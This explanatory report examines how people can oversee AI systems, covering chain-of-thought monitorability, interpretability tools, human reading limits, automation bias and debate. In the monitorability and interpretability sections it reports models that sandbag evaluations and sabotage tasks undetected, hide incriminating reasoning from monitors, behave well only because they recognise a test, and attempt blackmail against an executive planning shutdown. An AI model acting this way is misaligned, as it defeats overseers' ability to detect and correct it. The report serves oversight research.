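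Those models had little training in reasoning at length. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models with more of this training. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

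In another example from Anthropic, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum, another determined that its last digit was 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school. This after-the-fact explanation was wrong in the way Nisbett and Wilson would expect. It came from what people write about addition, and no text described the model's own method.

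None of these tasks required much reasoning. A model can follow a hint without writing about it, so the experiments mostly measure its tendency to mention influences. They don't refute the claim that hard problems force a model to write out its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work in which sufficiently difficult tasks did force models to reveal their reasoning. For overseers, being able to catch misbehaviour by reading the text, which researchers call *monitorability*, may also matter more than having a complete account.

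That paper proposes two measures that take little compute. *Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow the text, and *coverage* is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in it. A language model grades the text on both measures. But a chain of thought could score well and still omit the influence of a hint, since an argument for the hinted answer can be clear and complete. Developers would also need tests in which they know the model misbehaved and can count how often a monitor detects it.

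### A leading model that is harder to read

OpenAI ran tests of this kind on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on tests of controlling its own chain of thought, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol.

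OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The lower count is reassuring only if the flags didn't depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning, because a model that reveals less there would also draw fewer flags.

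The decline also seems to extend beyond tests in which the model was told to hide. Astra's system card, the technical report OpenAI published with it, distinguishes these tests from ones in which OpenAI did not try to change the model's behaviour. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, the card reports lower monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes another passage, which reports that Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths.

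OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding a code in ordinary-looking text, and it inferred that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that a model's tendency to write out its reasoning can fade while its need to do so remains. That need can also change, because it depends on how much a model can compute between tokens, which a developer can alter.

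Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes such a change. Astra reportedly uses a *looped transformer*, which sends information through the same layers several times before writing a token. If a 96-layer model went through all its layers four times, it could take 384 steps per token instead of 96, and a problem that once needed four tokens of written reasoning might need only one. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that new designs could let models reason without writing.

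The experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would copy looping and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They didn't claim that the technique had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead an industry-wide standard on monitorability. Both men helped write the 2025 paper.

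### Finding thoughts that a model doesn't write

If less reasoning appears in the text, overseers will have to look inside the model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report a way to do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They work at Anthropic and ran most of their experiments on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took their hypothesis from *global workspace theory*, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes without awareness, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can use.

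At each layer, a transformer represents the current token as a long list of numbers, $h$. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to that list at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, both at the same token $t$ and at later tokens $t'$, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$

Multiplying the numbers at a layer by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The high-scoring tokens are words the model is ready to output if the context calls for them, even if it never does. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the *Jacobian lens* and the part of the model's activity it picks out the *J-space*. The J-space never accounted for more than about 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity.

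The researchers gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens found it in the middle layers. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps of this kind produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the lens found 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

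Much of the model's work doesn't use the J-space. After reading a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 had "Spanish" in its J-space. When the researchers changed this to "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the strongest J-space contents barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgements, but brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero at the strongest setting. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. This supports the idea that written text can do some of the job of an internal workspace.

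The J-space also has a limited capacity. About 25 word patterns were active at once, but many were facets of one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were detectable at any point across all the relevant layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of an 80-word list was detectable after the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't read yet. The model seems to have been representing the category, somewhat as a person uses one chunk to stand for many items. Dehaene and Naccache, who commented on the work before publication, put human working memory at three or four slots. The numbers are similar, but they measure different things, because a model, unlike a person who has forgotten a word, can use attention to go back to any earlier token.

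The lens appeals to overseers mainly because it can reveal judgements missing from the text. In one test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and ignored them without comment, while its J-space contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud". In another, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that discovers an affair it could use to blackmail the executive about to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space, such remarks fell to 3 per cent and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. The model therefore behaved well in the ordinary test partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

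Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that an overseer could rely on the lens alone. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, some of its output makes no sense to people, and it lists concepts without showing how they are related. A well-practised harmful behaviour might also run automatically, as the Spanish did, and never enter the J-space.

### Why this doesn't show whether a model has experiences

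Philosophers distinguish *access consciousness* from *phenomenal consciousness*. Information is access-conscious if a system can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence for something like access consciousness in Claude, but took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

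What their results imply about experience depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop the version of global workspace theory that Gurnee and colleagues drew on, and they hold that being conscious of something is just having it in the workspace. They see the J-space as a sign of at least some degree of consciousness, though they also list important differences between Claude and people: Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and nothing sustains its activity between inputs as loops between brain regions do in people. According to recurrent processing theory, perception is conscious only because of those loops, so a single pass through a transformer would seem to be unconscious whatever it contains. If Seth is right that consciousness depends on living matter, the finding is irrelevant. We can't use an experiment on Claude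 to decide between these theories, because what it would show depends on which one is right.

The model's own reports don't settle the question either. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to narrate its stream of consciousness, it used the language of thoughts and feelings. When they suppressed part of the J-space, it described itself in flat, mechanical terms. Suppression had the same effect when the model described other people, such as someone waiting by the phone for news they dread, so the change doesn't show that the researchers had switched off whatever the model was reporting on. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, which a system could do whether or not it had any.

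## How much a person can take in and check

After a monitor flags a transcript, or the Jacobian lens turns up the word "fraud", a person usually has to read the material and decide what to do. People do this slowly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the throughput of human behaviour, meaning the information a person turns into distinguishable actions or judgements, at about 10 bits per second.

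### Ten bits per second

To measure throughput, Zheng and Meister ask how many different things a person could have done in a given time, and ignore any differences that don't matter to the task. Take a typist copying a handwritten page. A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second, which at five characters a word is 10 keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry nearly 5 bits. But English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter, and by Shannon's estimate a character carries only about 1 bit. The typist's throughput is therefore

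$2\ \text{words/s} \times 5\ \text{characters/word} \times 1\ \text{bit/character} = 10\ \text{bits/s}$

How hard a typist strikes each key doesn't count toward the information rate, but the predictability of the text does matter, because typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Markus Meister explains a fast typist's rate of about 10 bits per second by saying that the typist could produce about 1,000 (roughly 2^10) different strings of letters in the next second. Most people type more slowly. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

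Memory contests give similar figures. In Speed Cards, contestants study a shuffled deck for as long as they like and later have to recall its order. A deck has about 2^226 possible orders, and the 2018 record holder studied it for 12.74 seconds, so the rate was

$226\ \text{bits} / 12.74\ \text{s} \approx 17.7\ \text{bits/s}$

Zheng and Meister use a blindfolded Rubik's cube contest to argue that slow fingers are not mainly what holds a typist back. Tommy Cherry inspected his cube for 5.5 seconds, put on the blindfold and solved it in a little over seven. The cube has about 2^65 positions, so he took it in at 11.8 bits per second during the inspection, when he hardly had to move. If finger speed were the main limit, he should have needed far longer to solve the cube than to inspect it.

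Their estimates for other activities run from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing the right response to a signal | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Fast typing, or professional play at StarCraft | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
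| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The figure of 10 is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some of the spread probably comes from how information was counted. The figure for speaking is three times the figure for listening, although listeners generally keep up with speakers, which suggests that the underlying studies assigned different amounts of information to a word.

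Even 50 bits per second is tiny beside what the senses collect. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The retina compresses this, and the optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, compared with the typist's 10. Zheng and Meister round the ratio of sensory input to behavioural output to 10^8 and suggest that it may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. A single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits about as much as the typist does.

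### What the figure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. He expected the rate to be vastly higher with those signals included. He and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

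How much higher is hard to say. Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in the question, counts 14 groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second. That comes to

$14 \times \log_2 10 \times 10 \approx 465\ \text{bits/s}$

This calculation treats every joint as free to jump anywhere each tenth of a second, regardless of its previous movement or what the other joints are doing. Bodies move smoothly, so each new position is mostly predictable from the last. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* argues that people need almost no capacity to encode the predictable part of an input, and that only the unpredictable part should count. Zheng and Meister count a typed letter as 1 bit instead of 5 for the same reason. The 465 figure is therefore too high as a measure of information, although someone running over rocks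 may well process more than 10 bits per second.

Both sides can be right because they are counting different things. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits are the distinctions that change the outcome of a task. Much of the complexity of behaviour can instead lie in the structure of the body, lower-level nerve control and feedback from the senses. Sauerbrei himself called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

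Zheng and Meister use an experiment on kittens to answer the objection that people also absorb a great deal without noticing it. The kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. They saw only lines tilted up to about 20 degrees either side of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the natural 180, and this changed the wiring of their visual cortex. But a brain that had learned the new range perfectly would have gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example is persuasive for simple statistics such as the angles of lines, but less so for faces or languages, where there is far more to learn.

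Exceptional talent doesn't seem to help much either. Zheng and Meister consider an artist who draws whole cities after seeing them from a helicopter. If he correctly drew 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after a 45-minute flight, he would have taken in about 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second, and his real drawings get details wrong.

Deciding whether a piece of code is safe is a conscious task, and unconscious abilities such as balance don't speed it up. The relevant rate in the table is the one for reading, 28 to 45 bits per second. Even that is too high for checking, because it measures the text that passes a reader's eyes, and checking is slower than reading. A reviewer who spends four minutes on 1,000 words and then answers "acceptable" or "not acceptable" produces at most 1 bit in 240 seconds. The reviewer spends nearly all of that time looking for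 the few facts the answer depends on.

People are also limited in how fast they can weigh conflicting evidence. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) showed 30 people sets of one, three or five arrows for between a quarter of a second and two seconds, and asked which way most of them pointed. People were almost always right when the arrows agreed. When three pointed one way and two the other, accuracy fell towards chance as the time got shorter. Wu and colleagues estimated a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second, which is lower than Zheng and Meister's figure mostly because the two are calculated differently. Wu and colleagues take the logarithm of the number of arrows a person scans each second, so 3 to 4 bits corresponds to 8 to 16 arrows. Counting each arrow as one bit would give 8 to 16 bits per second and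 remove most of the disagreement.

Words per minute are a more practical unit than bits for planning oversight, because nobody knows how many bits a page of code holds for a given reviewer. A common figure for adult reading speed is about 250 words a minute.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

A reading speed applies only while the reader is paying attention. During the Second World War, radar operators sometimes missed submarines towards the end of a watch, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why. In his experiment, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face one step a second and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. The pointer made twelve double jumps in each half-hour. People missed about 16 per cent of them in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second.

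The task required people to process very little information. With 12 double jumps in 1,800 steps, each step carries less than 0.06 bits, under a hundredth of what a fast typist handles, so information overload can't explain the misses. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not decline in this way.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even in short searches. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures had one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. People who have found nothing for a long time tend to stop looking sooner.

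Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how these limits make automation hard to supervise. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including monitoring the automation. The operator can't do this well for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm could do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The operator also loses practice at the job itself, yet has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is hardest.

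Another of her ironies applies even more closely to AI. If a company uses a computer because it can decide faster or consider more than a person can, a person can't check its decisions step by step as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

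### Reading what 30,000 agents write

Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026. Suppose that each writes 50 tokens a second, or about 37.5 words. The number of people needed to read all of it as it appears, at 250 words a minute, is

$\dfrac{30{,}000 \times 50 \times 0.75 \times 60}{250} = 270{,}000$

That is nine readers for every agent, reading day and night. If each reader worked a 40-hour week, the company would need about 1.1 million of them. Agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to run, so they may average less than 50 tokens a second, but even half that rate would require 135,000 people reading at any moment.

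If people read only a random 1 per cent of transcripts, 2,700 readers are enough. Random samples are good at finding common faults. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a certain fault, a sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. But if an agent does something disastrous once, a 1 per cent sample has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. Sampling is therefore suited to what Gaube and colleagues call *systemic oversight*, which often uses data collected over days or weeks to correct the system, rather than *real-time oversight*, which tries to stop a single bad output before it does harm.

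Summarising every 10,000 words in 100 words would also bring the number down to 2,700, but the readers would see only what the summariser had thought worth including. If another AI system writes the summaries, the overseer is largely trusting that system.

A program can check the results of some work directly. When copies of Claude translated more than half a million lines of Bun's code, Bun's automatic tests did much of the checking that a reader would otherwise have had to do. At ten words a line, one person would need about 360 hours to read that much code once. But the tests could catch only the faults they were written to find.

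An automated monitor helps most, because it can read every transcript and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate how much people would still have to read. If each transcript is 10,000 words long, 30,000 agents produce about 9.7 million of them a day. Suppose ten contain serious misbehaviour, and the monitor catches nine of them but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless transcripts. It then flags about 9,700 a day. At 40 minutes each, reading them all would take roughly 810 people working eight-hour shifts, which a large company could afford.

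However, fewer than one in 1,000 of those flags would be real, so the readers would be looking for rare targets, as Mackworth's watchers and Wolfe's searchers were. If they missed 30 per cent of the real cases that were flagged, about six of the ten would be caught. A monitor with a tenth as many false alarms would need only 81 readers, and about one flag in a hundred would be real, which would probably make the readers more accurate too. Because real weapons are rare, airport X-ray machines insert images of fake ones into the pictures of luggage. A company could similarly slip in transcripts that it knows to be bad, to keep readers alert and measure how many they miss.

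People can shift their attention quickly, and this arrangement uses that strength. Meister told The Transmitter that a driver can switch between the mirrors and the speedometer in an instant, and that each needs a different 10 bits. An overseer who can't take in much can still choose quickly what to take in, if something reliable indicates where to look.

### Overseeing a machine like a member of staff

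Companies already oversee people without reading all of their work. Google DeepMind relied on this in a 2025 *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case concerned whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind assumed that the model would be under at least as much oversight as human employees.

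DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight of employees had historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. To succeed under comparable oversight, an AI system would therefore need to be as stealthy as the best humans and to understand its own situation. DeepMind tested the model for both abilities and concluded that they were not strong enough.

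In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers disputed the first step. They praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument, but called the claim about employees an "intuitive analogy" because they found no case studies or formal threat modelling behind it. They also gave two counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither disaster required stealth, because someone had access to an important system and the ordinary controls failed.

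The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike fully fits. Both were also accidents, and a defender of the safety case could rightly say that a saboteur, unlike someone who makes a mistake, has to plan the damage and keep colleagues from noticing. But this doesn't restore the claim that the saboteur must be among the most skilled. A harmful change that looks like an honest mistake might get through the same controls as a real one, and writing it seems well within the ability of an ordinary programmer. The good record of employee oversight is also weaker evidence than it appears. Few employees want to destroy their company, so the record doesn't show that oversight would stop someone who did.

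Differences in speed weaken the analogy further. A manager who reads 250 words a minute can keep up with nearly five people who each type 51 words a minute. An agent writing 50 tokens a second produces 2,250 words a minute, so keeping up with it would take nine such readers. The same review rules and number of reviewers would therefore provide much weaker oversight of an agent than of a person.

In other ways, developers can watch an AI system more closely than any employer can watch staff. They can record everything it does, run another program over the whole record, and test the same model with the same opportunity to misbehave a thousand times before deploying it. Whether the oversight is "at least as strong" depends on which of these a company does and what the system can access. The reviewers complained that the safety case did not settle this. It covered "internal deployment" but did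 not detail which teams would use the model and who would oversee it, or say whether the term included all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and is responsible for Android, Chrome and Gmail.

### When the machine advises its overseer

Most ways of reducing the overseer's workload use another machine to filter, summarise or recommend. People tend to rely too much on such help, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Linda Skitka and colleagues showed one form of it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had an automatic aid that warned them of events on their instruments. When the aid failed to warn them of an event, they noticed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for participants working without an aid.

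People also follow wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

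Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require that people can effectively oversee those systems, understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. However, awareness alone seems to offer little protection, because a radiologist can know all about automation bias and still have no way of telling which suggestion is wrong.

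An AI system might also argue for its answer. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Checking a proof or a program is different from deciding whether to donate, because an overseer can sometimes test a claim directly. But an overseer without time to test it has to rely on how convincing the explanation is, and these results suggest that an AI system can make an explanation convincing whether or not it is correct.

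### Combining judgements that fail differently

A person who is no more accurate overall than the machine can still improve on it if the two make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, propose building oversight on such differences, which they call *complementarity*. In October they reported the largest test of the idea on safety tasks so far. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying, whether an agent's plan was unsafe, or whether a factual statement was true. Three people judged each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

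Without help, the people were right 62.5 per cent of the time and Anthropic's model Sonnet 65.3 per cent. They were often right about different questions.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the model would be right 78 per cent of the time. Adding a second model is less useful, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Errors by Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for errors by people and a model. These figures come from hard questions, because Shi and colleagues chose only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent. Model errors, and chances to correct them, are therefore more common here than in ordinary work.

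They then tried two ways of helping the raters. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without indicating its top choice. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7 per cent with the first method and 64.5 per cent with the second. But on the questions Sonnet had got wrong, raters with Sonnet's help were right 20.6 per cent of the time, down from 36.7 per cent without it. The errors that raters could correct fell from 12.7 to about 7 per cent of all questions. Gemini's help had a similar effect.

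The harm to safety was clearest when raters judged detailed, unsafe plans for agents. Unaided raters judged 89.7 per cent of these correctly, compared with 81.2 per cent with the first method and 84.9 per cent with the second. The methods made raters better at recognising safe plans, but this is less useful if the purpose of oversight is to catch unsafe ones.

Hiding which answer the model preferred didn't protect people from its mistakes. On the questions about lying models, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time. The wrong answer may have come with better-sounding reasons. The second method mostly failed to give people a share of the work. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the parts itself, which left the raters to look over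 its answers, much like Bainbridge's operators.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison and don't claim that the help itself caused the differences between the groups. Each method used a different model, so nobody can tell whether a result came from the method or the model. The assistants also had no web search, while the models they were compared with had it for the factual questions. That might explain some of the 26-point drop in accuracy on one factual dataset when people used the first method. The raters weren't specialists, and an expert might resist bad advice better, as the experienced radiologists did.

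Another approach keeps the person's and the machine's answers separate and has a program choose between them, for example by trusting the machine when it reports high confidence. Shi and colleagues tested this on 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human groups. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 percentage points below using only the better of the two sources. Such a rule has to detect when the machine is wrong, and the machine's stated confidence is only a rough guide. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Sonnet's confidence scored 0.73 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and Gemini's scored 0.68.

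Gaube and colleagues call it *synergy* when people and AI together do better than either alone. They rank it as the most demanding form of oversight, above spotting errors and taking over when the AI fails. The experiments suggest that synergy is hard to reach because help from the machine saves reading but makes the person's mistakes more like the machine's. A judgement made without that help is useful because the machine hasn't influenced it, but the person then has to read the material in full, at 250 words a minute.

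A company could compromise by getting independent judgements on a sample and sending only the disagreements to someone with more time. In Shi and colleagues' data, only people or only Sonnet got about 28 per cent of the questions right, so reviewing the disagreements could in principle correct many errors. It would help much less with the 22 per cent that both got wrong, because where they gave the same wrong answer there would be no disagreement to review.

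## Checking methods designed for a limited judge

People who judge an AI system's work without its help have to read everything, but if they use its help, they tend to adopt its mistakes. To avoid this problem, researchers have proposed methods in which AI systems do the lengthy work and people settle only small questions. They call these methods *scalable oversight* because they should let people judge work they could not judge unaided.

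These methods rely on answers being easier to check than to produce. Finding a route shorter than 3,000 kilometres through 50 cities can take an enormous amount of searching, but anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances.

### What a judge with limited time can settle

To work out how much a limited judge could do, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions this program can settle depend on who helps it. For a question of 100 symbols, a program whose steps grow as the square of the length needs 10,000 steps, while one whose steps double with each extra symbol needs about 10^30, which is far too many.

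| Who helps the judge | What the judge can settle | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Questions it can answer itself in polynomial time | P |
| One adviser | Questions where a "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check | NP |
| Two debaters | Questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took | PSPACE |

The route belongs in the second row. An adviser who claims that *no* route is shorter than 3,000 kilometres may have nothing short to show the judge, but an opponent can refute a false claim of this kind by producing a shorter route. Let $H$ be the judge's program, $q$ the question, $x$ a statement by a debater called Alice and $y$ the reply by her opponent, Bob. Alice can win if

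$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1$

which means that she can say something to which Bob has no successful reply. Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula, and the third row of the table describes debates whose number of exchanges can grow with the question. Who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves is a question of this kind. A novice can't tell who is ahead in the middle of a game, but can count the score after two strong players have played it out.

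The result requires debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and a judge who never gets the small questions wrong. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy. For real debates, they relied on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully, and they said people would have to test that claim.

### Finding the one disputed step

Suppose Alice does a calculation with 1,024 steps. Each step multiplies the current number by 3 and keeps the last four digits. Bob agrees with her starting number but says her final answer is wrong.

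1. Alice states the number after step 512.
2. If that number is wrong, she made a mistake in the first half. If it is right, her mistake is in the second half, because the final answer is wrong. Bob says which half to examine.
3. Alice states the number in the middle of that half, Bob chooses again, and they continue in the same way.

After ten halvings, one step remains. Perhaps it is step 701, where both accept 2,417 as the input and Alice says that the output is 7,261. The judge multiplies 2,417 by 3, gets 7,251 and rules for Bob. The judge has done one multiplication instead of 1,024, and a calculation of about a million steps would need only ten more halvings. If all of Alice's steps had been correct, Bob could not have led the judge to a faulty one.

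In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little the judge has to read. In their version of debate, Alice writes out the whole computation and Bob points to one operation. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result at that point and the two inputs to it. For a computation with $s$ elementary logical operations, this takes at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or 13 bits for 1,024 operations and 23 for a million. A fast typist, at 10 bits per second, types that much in two or three seconds. But this count holds only if the judge already knows how the computation is laid out and what rule applies at each point. A person checking one line of an unfamiliar proof may first need an hour to learn what the symbols mean.

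Halving also fails if the process involves chance. A record of 1,024 coin tosses that all came up heads is almost certainly false, but a judge could not reject any single toss in it. Irving and colleagues left open how to debate such cases.

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a judge to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen bright pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Then two search programs that could see the whole picture took turns choosing which pixels to reveal to the judge. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong digit named in advance. The honest player won on 88.9 per cent of the pictures, even though the researchers counted a picture as lost if any of the nine possible wrong digits succeeded. With four pixels instead of six, debate raised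 the judge's accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

When the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance, the honest player won only 74.4 per cent of games with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four, so making a debater commit to a position made a large difference. However, the players couldn't fake pixels the way a debater who uses words can make false claims.

### Splitting a question among many judges

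A related method splits a hard question into easier ones. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called it iterated amplification. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. A model learns to imitate a person's answers to easy questions.
2. The person takes a harder question, splits it into parts, asks the model about each part and combines the answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes this combination of a person and a model $M$ as $\text{Amp}(M)$.
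3. The model learns to imitate the combination, so that it can answer the harder question directly.
4. The person uses the improved model to tackle questions that are harder still.

If every question splits into ten, a model that has gone through six rounds stands in for about a million small judgements. Each is made, in effect, by a short-lived judge who sees only one small question. Griffiths attributed people's habit of splitting problems to the limited capacity of one brain, and amplification uses the same approach to organise oversight. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates both methods to *factored cognition*, in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on algorithmic problems, which split neatly, but many questions that people care about may not.

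Small mistakes can also add up. If an answer depends on 1,024 small judgements and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 36 per cent. Debate avoids some of these judgements because the debaters choose what to examine. To pick the best of 1,000 holiday destinations, Alice names one and Bob tries to name a better one. A tree of judges who each compare two destinations needs ten rounds, like a knockout tournament.

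Splitting also limits how much any one judge sees, which matters if a very capable system could write text that manipulates its reader. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an online explanation of Christiano's approach, distinguishes *high-bandwidth oversight*, in which each judge sees a good deal of material, from *low-bandwidth oversight*, in which each sees so little that researchers could try every possible input in advance.

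A judge who sees 20 bits can receive about a million (2^20) different inputs. At a minute each, nine people could test them all in about a year. A 500-word page carries about 2,500 bits by Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, so there are about 10^750 possible pages, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

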